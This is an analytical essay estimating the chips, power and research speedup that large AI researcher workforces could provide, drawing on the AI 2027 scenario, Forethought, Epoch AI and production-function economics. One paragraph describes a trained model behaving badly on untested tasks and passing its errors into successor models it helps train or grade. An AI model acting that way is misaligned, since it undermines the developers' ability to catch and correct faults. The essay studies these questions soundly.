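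Defenders of molecular manufacturing answer that no single failure is decisive. Freitas and Merkle argue that there are vast numbers of possible robot arms and chemical reactions, so if one doesn't work, engineers can adopt another. This is a good reply to the claim that such machines are impossible, but a weaker one to doubts about how soon they could be built, because engineers would have to search through the alternatives and eventually get the arm, the reaction, the power supply and the error correction to work together in one machine.

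### Hanson on the distance left

Robin Hanson thinks Drexler is right about the physics but wrong about the timing. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson (2013) called *Nanosystems* Drexler's best book and doubted that much in it was badly mistaken. He argued that known physical laws can show that a machine is possible but give almost no information about when anyone will build it. Drexler's conclusions would be just as true if technology improved at its present rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia.

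Hanson mainly objected that Drexler expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive suddenly but gave no argument for this, except that people could do many things quickly once they had it. He pointed out that a jet can circle the world in a day or two, but that never meant the first country with any industry could conquer the world.

He guessed that engineers had covered 10% to 30% of the distance to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*. He saw no sign that progress was speeding up, so he concluded that the rest would take one to three centuries, though his figures imply 63 to 243 years. He didn't explain how he measured the distance, and he asked experts for better estimates. Yudkowsky, an advocate of nanotechnology, guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, which proved wrong. Drexler and two co-authors had been more careful in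 1991. Ventura recounts that when they addressed how long it would take, they answered "No one knows".

One of Hanson's readers accepted his estimate of how long human researchers would take, but expected machine intelligence to shorten that time. If that is right, AI can't initially get its speed from nanocomputers, because it would have to invent them first.

### Can enough hardware produce AI?

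In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that somebody with nanocomputers would create AI by brute force, using huge amounts of computing in place of understanding. One reader replied that no realistic amount of computing would be enough, and asked for an argument that it would. Another thought only the software was missing, because IBM's Roadrunner, which that year became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, already matched common estimates of the brain's computing power.

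The doubts are justified if brute force means doing what evolution did, trying designs almost blindly until one of them thinks. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past performed roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. At Drexler's 10²¹ instructions a second, a cubic centimetre of nanocomputer would take about three trillion years to match that. A cubic metre would take three million years and use 100 gigawatts.

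Training needs far less computing, because the computer works out which adjustments will improve the model instead of trying them blindly. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Roadrunner could have done that in ten years at full speed, given the program and the training text. So the second reader was right that the software was missing, but most of the hardware was missing too. Training a model takes much more computing than running it, and comparing a computer with one working brain leaves out the training.

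Large-scale training on ordinary chips has produced systems such as OpenAI's research intern, and nobody had to write down how to do the research. The claim that no realistic amount of computing would be enough was therefore wrong. Yudkowsky was also too pessimistic about the hardware, since these systems didn't require nanocomputers.

Better algorithms also contributed. Counted in orders of magnitude, they account for close to half of the yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Another doubt, raised by a reader in 2008 and still open, is that physical limits such as the speed of light might cap how intelligent anything can become. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that any such limit be far above the human level, and present systems give little evidence about where it is.

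The debugging objection applies more strongly to AI than it did to nanocomputers. OpenAI can read and change every one of GPT-3's 175 billion numbers, just as programmers can change every bit in a computer. But nobody chose those numbers for a stated purpose, so an engineer can't simply look through them for the wrong one. A trained model can pass its tests and still behave badly on a task they didn't cover, with no part visibly failing. If developers use that model to write the training code for its successor or grade the successor's answers, its mistakes can pass into the new model before anyone notices them.

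## How much computing a million researcher-years would take

Until someone builds a nanocomputer, AI researchers have to run on chips that companies can buy. How much work they do depends on how many copies are running and how fast each one works:

researcher-years per calendar year = copies × speed relative to a human researcher

### Two imagined workforces

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research. In October 2027, the company runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times as fast as a person. At that rate they would supply almost 19 million researcher-years a year, or 1.6 million a month.

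Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, starts with a smaller workforce in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It imagines that an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. A company with a thousand researchers would then have 30,000 systems doing 900,000 researcher-years of work a year.

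Neither total accounts for the copies working nonstop, while a human researcher works about 2,000 hours a year. If the speeds compare an hour of AI thought with an hour of human thought, both totals should be 4.4 times higher, at about 82 million researcher-years for AI 2027 and 3.9 million for Forethought.

Forethought also considers the workforce that might follow a millionfold gain in effective compute. It uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that such a gain might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The 30,000 systems would become 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Together they would supply 3.6 billion researcher-years a year before any adjustment for working hours. That is 4,000 times as much labour as before, and the rest of the gain would go into making each system more capable.

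### Two estimates of the chips

The simplest way to estimate the chips is to give human thought a rate in tokens. At one token a second, or about 45 words a minute, a researcher gets through 7.2 million tokens in 2,000 hours. A language model does roughly two operations for each of the numbers it uses to write a token, so a model that uses 100 billion numbers needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A million researcher-years then takes:

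10⁶ years × 7.2 × 10⁶ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP = 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at best and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, or 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year. At that rate, doing a million researcher-years of work in one year would take about 114 chips. The total computing would be only five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

An estimate based on the brain gives a much larger number. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a million brains do 10²¹, and simulating them would take 2.5 million chips. Forethought's estimate that human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP implies a similar rate, since a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would reach that total in about 30 years.

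Simulated brains that worked nonstop would need fewer chips, because about 228,000 brains could supply a million researcher-years, and they would run on 570,000 chips. If each brain took 10¹³ FLOP per second, the low end of Freitas and Merkle's range for the brain, 5,700 chips would be enough.

The brain estimate is 5,000 times the token estimate for each second of thought. The token estimate is certainly too low, but the brain estimate may be too high, since an AI doesn't have to copy everything a brain does.

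### Why a token is worth less than a second of research

AI systems already write far more tokens than the first estimate requires. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. Models read most of those tokens and write the rest. If they write one token for every 25 they read, as Epoch AI assumes for coding agents, they write as much in a year as 840 million researchers would at one token a second.

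Much of that output is chat and search summaries. But if even 1% of it went into research, then by the token estimate, that 1% would equal the work of more than eight million extra researchers. The world has about ten million scientists, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. AI has not come close to doubling the research they produce.

Part of the difference is the time chips spend reading. Epoch AI worked through this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model that contains a trillion numbers and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Before the model writes anything, the chips process its input and store notes on every token. They then write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they fetch both the model's numbers and the stored notes from memory. Fetching them usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

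Operators have the model write for hundreds of users at once, so that one fetch of its 500 gigabytes serves all of them. But each conversation has its own notes, which have to be fetched separately. The notes for a 128,000-token conversation take up about four gigabytes, so 120 such conversations require about as much fetching as the model itself.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of its GB200 and GB300 chips. Epoch AI calculated that together they could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000, a length coding agents often work with. Each of these chips has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so a million researcher-years at one token a second would take the equivalent of 97 H100s with the shorter inputs and 3,900 with the longer ones.

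Memory also limits how many agents can run at once. Long conversations fill up a chip's fast memory, and operators then have to move some of the data to slower memory, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that different kinds of agent need very different proportions of arithmetic, memory speed and memory size. A chip's FLOP alone is therefore not enough to work out how many agents it can run.

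Agents also write a lot that never reaches the final result. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, assumes eight tokens of reasoning for each token of an answer. When companies use a model to generate training data, they have it make many attempts and keep the best, and Dean guessed that it writes sixteen tokens for each one they keep. If both ratios applied to research, the 3,900 chips would become 500,000.

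That is close to the 570,000 chips for simulated brains, but the agreement is partly luck. One token a second comes to 5.4 million words a year, far more than any researcher writes, so that rate must already include some unspoken thought. Multiplying by eight for hidden reasoning may count that thought twice.

Some agents already use tokens on this scale. The OpenAI engineer Peter Steinberger ran 100 coding agents for 30 days, and they used 603 billion tokens, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. This is about 2,300 tokens a second for each agent. An average request involved 79,000 tokens, so the agents almost certainly read much more than they wrote.

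Using more tokens doesn't help if the model can't do the work. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of its research staff. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, so an agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's. Better models may close that gap, but they may also take more computing to run. Dean expected the best model of early 2027 to use 10 trillion numbers for each token, a hundred times as many as in the first estimate.

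Dean's forecast falls between the two estimates. He expected the company in AI 2027 to run its AI researchers on the equivalent of a million H100s in late 2027, mostly using chips designed for inference. Those researchers would do 82 million researcher-years of work a year, so each million researcher-years would take about 12,000 H100s running for a year.

| Basis of the estimate | H100s, or equivalent, for a million researcher-years in a year |
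|---|---|
| One token a second, short inputs | about 100 |
| One token a second, inputs of 128,000 tokens | 3,900 |
| Dean's forecast for late 2027 | 12,000 |
| Long inputs, hidden reasoning and discarded attempts | 500,000 |
| Simulated brains that work nonstop | 570,000 |
| Simulated brains that rest as much as people do | 2.5 million |

### The world's chips and power

The world has enough chips for even the largest of these estimates. Epoch AI measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. Its *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025.

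Neither figure covers 2026, but we can roughly update them. According to Epoch AI, the stock of chips tripled in 2025, and sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Chips sold in 2025 therefore made up about two thirds of the stock at the end of that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, the world will have between 40 and 57 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. The largest estimate, 2.5 million, would be about 5% of that.

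80,000 Hours similarly argued that if models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could do as much work as millions of engineers.

Power is not an obstacle at this scale either. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. At the same rates, 2.5 million H100s would need 3.9 gigawatts and cost $125 billion. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares this to the power demand of New York State, which peaks at about 31 gigawatts by Epoch AI's figures.

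Running today's agents takes much less power than simulating brains. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays real coding sessions to measure how many agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow. At the lowest setting, at least three quarters of requests must produce 20 tokens a second or more. The sessions have an average input of about 27,000 tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the test also includes the delays while agents wait for their tools.

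Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, reports that Nvidia's GB300 system ran 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as the older H200. At that rate, a million agents would need about 11 megawatts for the chips and their memory. The rest of a data centre typically at least doubles the total. For comparison, a million human brains use about 20 megawatts.

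Drexler's sapphire block would have used 15 megawatts to do 4.4 million researcher-years of work in a calendar year. If each of these agents were as good as a researcher, hour for hour, a million of them running nonstop would do the same amount of work on similar power. In total labour, ordinary chips are therefore already close to what Drexler expected from nanotechnology, provided that the agents become good enough. But the block would do a million years of serial work in that year, while each agent, running at human speed, would do only one.

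The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

### What one company can spare

A single company has only a fraction of the world's chips, and it needs most of them for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025. OpenAI used the most, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million and Anthropic with 1.19 million. Over the year, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development.

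If OpenAI had stopped training models and serving customers, all its chips at that time could have simulated 700,000 brains, still short of a million.

Dean expected the leading company of late 2027 to use 6% of its computing to run AI researchers. He expected 35% to go to experiments, 22% to generating training data, 20% to training, 13% to customers, and most of the rest to monitoring the AI systems. He kept the researchers' share small because a larger workforce would have left too little computing for its experiments.

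OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadruples again in 2026, the company will end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents. Six percent of that, about 420,000, could supply about 730,000 researcher-years a year by the estimate for sleepless brains, or 35 million by Dean's figures. So when a company first has an AI system able to replace a researcher, it could already have enough chips for roughly a million researcher-years a year without giving up its other work.

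An estimate based on prices is more cautious. Steinberger's agents cost $13,000 each for the month, but would have cost about $3,000 each if he had turned off a faster, more expensive mode. At the lower price, a million agents would cost $36 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If it spent 6% of that on agents at Steinberger's lower price, it could run about 67,000 of them nonstop. They would supply about 290,000 researcher-years a year if they were as good as human researchers. The number could be higher, because a company running its own model doesn't have to pay list prices.

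Companies are moving quickly towards such a workforce. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day through coding agents, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. If that continued for a year, spending would grow about 4,000-fold, so OpenAI will soon have to slow the growth or take computing away from training, experiments or customers.

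### How fast one copy can think

Buying more chips increases the number of copies much more than the speed of each one. In May 2026, most leading models wrote between 30 and 60 tokens a second for each user, according to Epoch AI. In Nvidia's own tests, its newer Vera Rubin system reached about 280 tokens a second with a model of 1.6 trillion parameters, while the previous generation stayed below 180, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*. Smaller models can run faster still. Artificial Analysis plans to test speeds of up to 2,000 tokens a second, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, based on services already on the market.

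If people think at one token a second, a copy would have to write a million tokens a second to fit a million serial years of thinking into one calendar year. At Dean's estimate of ten words a second, it would need about 13 million tokens a second. The fastest small model is therefore 500 to 6,700 times too slow, and the large model on Vera Rubin is 3,600 to 48,000 times too slow.

The chips can't write all the tokens of an answer at once, because each token depends on the ones before it. Operators get around this in part with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. If the predictions are right, this saves the large model several steps. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding roughly triples writing speed.

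Each step still has a minimum duration. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with real systems, it found a delay of about 5 thousandths of a second per step that did not depend on the number of users. Much of this delay comes from the chips communicating with one another and scheduling their work. It limits a system to 200 steps a second, or about 600 tokens a second with speculative decoding.

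If a model with a hundred layers wrote a million tokens a second, one token per step, it would have 10 billionths of a second for each layer. That is about 14 clock cycles on an A100, less than half the time the chip takes to fetch data from its nearest shared memory. No change in software could make such a chip fast enough. Giving every connection its own circuit, as the chip engineer proposed, would avoid most of this fetching.

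Keeping the model's numbers on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic circuits also helps. By Dean's figures, Cerebras's chip, which is made from an entire silicon wafer, can move data 5,800 times as fast as an H100. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, so Kimi K2.6 would need at least twelve chips, at $2 million to $3 million each.

Operators can also speed up each copy by running fewer copies. Dean worked out this trade-off for a model with 10 trillion parameters and a thousand of the inference chips he expected in 2027. If each chip holds one instance of the model and serves 440 users at once, the chips run 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens a second. If the operator instead spreads each instance over ten chips and serves only ten users per instance, the chips run only a thousand copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but the chips' total output falls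 by 93%.

The company in AI 2027 runs 330,000 copies, but it could have run more at a lower speed. Dean expected companies to prefer speed more strongly from 2028, as additional copies became less useful. Better hardware also lets a company run more fast copies on the same power. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from Vera Rubin as from its predecessor when each user got 160 tokens a second.

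Better algorithms would probably increase the number of AI copies more than their speed. Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold gain in effective compute would make each copy only four times faster. At that rate, going from Forethought's 30 times human speed to a million times would take seven or eight such gains, or about 45 orders of magnitude. Forethought expects software to reach its limits after 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Developers could put more of each gain into speed, but they would then have fewer or less capable copies.

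A faster copy also spends more of its time waiting for tools. In the Artificial Analysis test, a typical tool call takes about a second. An agent that writes 280 tokens a second also takes a second to write a 280-token instruction, so it is idle half the time.

Without such waits, a model writing 280 tokens a second could finish the 83-year, thousand-step problem in a little over 15 weeks if people think at one token a second, or in about four years if they think at ten words a second, as Dean assumed.

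## How much progress extra AI researchers can produce

If an AI company multiplied its research labour by a million, its research would speed up by much less than a million times. The parallel penalty would waste much of the extra labour, and the researchers would have to share the company's chips to run their experiments. Economists have a simple formula for each limit, but the results depend on numbers that nobody has measured well.

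### Dividing the work

The usual formula for the parallel penalty is a power law:

pace of progress = constant × labour^λ

If the exponent λ (lambda) is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5, a million times the labour gives 1,000 times the pace, and at 0.3 it gives about 63 times. To make progress a million times faster, a field would need a trillion times the labour at λ = 0.5 and 10²⁰ times at λ = 0.3.

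A field of 10,000 researchers normally takes a century to do a million researcher-years of work. If it did that work in one year, it would make ten years' worth of normal progress with an exponent of 0.5 on research effort, and about four years' worth with an exponent of 0.3.

These exponents are examples, and the true value is uncertain. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* explains that economists have no clean way to measure a stock of ideas, so they use indirect methods that give inconsistent estimates.

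The penalty applies to extra copies but not to faster thinking, because a faster mind has no extra colleagues to coordinate with. In Forethought's scenario, 30 AI systems replace each researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast as a human. With an exponent of 0.5, 30 systems at human speed do the work of about 5.5 researchers, and thinking 30 times as fast raises that to about 164. If the penalty applied to the whole 900-fold increase in labour, the gain would be only 30-fold. But a company that tried to reach a millionfold increase would face the penalty on most of it, because adding chips mostly allows more copies rather than faster thinking.

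Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from production. A factory with twice the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as much, but a research team twice the size might make the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, also thinks the power law is too generous, because it implies that a large enough team could progress at any speed. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore assumes that the tools for dividing up research and combining the results limit how many researchers can contribute at once. If a company's tools can coordinate at most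 100,000 AI researchers, another 900,000 would add nothing until the tools improve.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's code and notes immediately. But they tend to share blind spots. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

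A test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives some idea of how quickly the returns can fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with the volunteers, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but progress had almost stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

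This is evidence against the idea that more AI labour always produces more progress, but it comes from one task, and METR drew the agents' curve from a single run. It also doesn't separate the parallel penalty from the effect of easy ideas running out. Trammell suggests separating them by giving teams of different sizes the same problem and the same amount of time.

### Sharing the chips

AI companies already use most of their research chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experimental training, and 10% into the final training runs of its models. If a company adds AI researchers without adding chips for them to experiment on, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

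To work out how much this matters, economists use a constant-elasticity production function:

pace = [a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute, labour and the pace of progress all start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters compared with labour. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1, a unit of either can always replace a fixed amount of the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes compute^a × labour^(1 − a), so extra labour always helps, but each doubling of labour less than doubles the pace. If ρ is negative, fixed compute puts a maximum on the pace, however much labour is added.

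Suppose that the weights are equal, compute stays fixed and labour rises a millionfold. If ρ is −0.2, labour^ρ is 0.063. The average of 1 and 0.063 is 0.532, and raising that to the power of −5 gives a pace about 24 times the original. Other values of ρ give very different results:

| Substitution parameter ρ | 900 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
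| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |

At −0.5, the company gets nearly all of the possible speedup from the first 900-fold increase in labour. Another thousandfold increase, to a million, adds less than a tenth.

The speedup also depends on the weight given to each input. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, each input's starting weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour has a weight of a third, a millionfold increase in labour speeds up research 100-fold at ρ = 0, 6.5-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 2.2-fold at ρ = −0.5.

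The parallel penalty reduces these gains further. If λ is 0.5 and applies to the combined effect of compute and labour, the 1,000-fold speedup in the table becomes 32-fold and the 24-fold speedup becomes about fivefold.

### What the companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can replace compute in AI research. They gathered figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

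Whitfill and Wu's method relies on the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. They measured this response as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). ρ is positive when σ is above 1 and negative when σ is below 1.

When they measured compute as raw computing power, they found an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that compute per researcher rose 2.58% for each 1% fall in the relative price of computing. This implies a ρ of about 0.61. With that ρ, equal weights and no parallel penalty, a million times the labour would speed up research about 320,000-fold.

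But an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a much larger one. Whitfill and Wu also counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, by dividing its research compute by its training compute. On this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Yet the companies had shifted a growing share of their spending from wages to compute, which suggests that extra researchers could not replace the experiments.

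The elasticity in this version was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, research needs experiments and labour in fixed proportions, so a million times the labour would produce no extra progress without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw computing power were the right measure, adjusting for model size should not have changed the result. It changed the result completely, which counts against the higher estimate. The lower estimate also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed.

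The ratio may be wrong even for OpenAI. If experiments took 90% of its research and development computing in 2024, they used nine times as much as final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. An error that stayed the same from year to year would not affect the estimates, but if the true ratio changed as the companies grew, both estimates could be wrong.

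Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in a 2026 paper. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Newer theory has not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from people, but leaves the compute needed for experiments to future work.

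### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

Before anyone had data from AI companies, sceptics used an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. If AI research works the same way, it could never go more than about six times faster without more chips. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this limit is too low.

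The manufacturing figures come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Nobody has tested the formula over a thousandfold increase, let alone a millionfold one. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become faster and more capable. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median estimate that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

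Davidson also notes that labour and capital replace each other more easily over longer periods. A factory that doubles its staff may have nothing for the new workers to do this year, but over a decade it can change how it makes things to use them. He thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because they would still have to run experiments to find out which new methods worked.

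Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can test twice as many models of that ability. Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of these a company can run. Davidson answers that the number the world could run fell sharply over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. If the number did fall, Whitfill and Wu's assumption that it stayed constant is probably wrong.

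Davidson rejects the low ceilings mainly because he thinks a vast number of excellent researchers, using today's chips, could stop failing experiments early, learn more from small ones, make every part of the software more efficient and look for entirely new methods. He finds it implausible that the combined speedup would be less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it would be less than thirtyfold. He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0.

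The argument is partly circular, since a guess about the maximum speed determines the value of ρ, which then determines the maximum speed. But it does show that anyone who accepts the manufacturing figure of −0.4 must also believe that trillions of researchers, however able or fast, could not make progress even six times faster.

Davidson also argues that developers need only one way around the bottleneck. If architecture research needs huge experiments, developers could work on training data, or on the software that lets a model use tools. In principle, AI researchers could work through an experiment's arithmetic themselves instead of running it, but on real chips that would take far more computing.

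He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Even with ρ in his favoured range and equal weights, a millionfold increase in labour could multiply the pace of progress by anywhere from 24 to 1,000, before any separate penalty for working in parallel.

### Gains that need larger training runs

Computing may also limit progress because some algorithms save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can't get the full benefit of these algorithms.

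Anson Ho of Epoch AI bases this argument on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They compared the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the transformer, which replaced it. An LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as much computing to do as well as a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much to do as well as one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The transformer's advantage roughly quadrupled when the computing used to train it increased 30-fold.

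Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and estimated that improved algorithms gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and the discovery that developers should train smaller models on more text.

If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs. That would also weaken Davidson's argument about large experiments. Progress could have stayed fast while those experiments became scarcer, because growing training runs kept making the earlier ideas more valuable.

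Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model, in which a system's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of that compute and the quality of its algorithms. If both are 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers then make the algorithms a million times better but get no more compute, capability is still 100.

However, the evidence for scale dependence relies on a large extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained no LSTM with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their result depends on extending a trend about a millionfold. AI companies may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed amount of computing would look for different algorithms, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

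Better data may be another way around this limit. Ho attributes much of the recent gain to it, including text that larger models write to train smaller ones. Writing in February 2026, he notes that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That is hard to explain if progress comes mainly from larger training runs.

Epoch AI is usually on the sceptical side of this debate, and Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks. Even so, he thinks there is about a 15% chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year, which is within Davidson's range.

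### Five researchers on 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about how much extra labour would help. The interviewers asked each of them to imagine that their company had the AI workforce from Forethought's scenario, with 900 times the labour. The AI copies would have their own chips, and the computing for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

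| Researcher | Time that progress would take without and with the AI workforce | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 |

Most of them said the main obstacle was the time and computing that experiments take. One said their company already had a queue of experiments waiting for chips, so more researchers would not help enormously. Another thought AI researchers might create more work for one another, as human engineers do when they review each other's code.

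The interviewed researchers disagreed most about how much computing a company could save. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at the smallest useful scale would make them ten times faster, while Researcher 1 expected a gain of 5%. Researcher 3 also thought that allocating people and chips better could speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, but was very uncertain, while Researcher 4 said it "doesn't matter very much". One interviewee explained that small experiments might mislead because some methods may only help larger models. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers works well for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but might not improve GPT-2 at all. A company that experimented only on models as small as GPT-2 could have rejected one of the most useful methods in the field.

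Five people are too few to show what AI researchers in general believe, and the interviewers found these five through their own contacts. They were also interviewed in early 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, so they had to imagine what working with AI colleagues would be like. But none of them expected anything close to a 900-fold speedup.

The average answer was a fivefold speedup of AI progress as a whole. Forethought later converted this to about tenfold for software alone, by assuming that software and computing had each produced half of recent progress. With equal weights, the production function gives a tenfold speedup from 900 times the labour when ρ is −0.2. At that value, no amount of labour could make software progress more than 32 times faster.

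Other evidence Forethought considered gave higher figures. Researchers the AI 2027 team interviewed thought that working with a tenth of the computing would slow their own progress by only 40%. With some further assumptions, this implies a 21-fold speedup from the same AI workforce. Forethought settled on a range of 2 to 32 times the recent pace of software progress, with a median of 8.

### The slow corporation

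Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the problem from the opposite direction. They ask how much an AI company would lose if its researchers were slower and fewer, and use the answer to judge how much it would gain from faster and more numerous ones. They imagine three companies that use the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
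|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | today's median | a typical mix | equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

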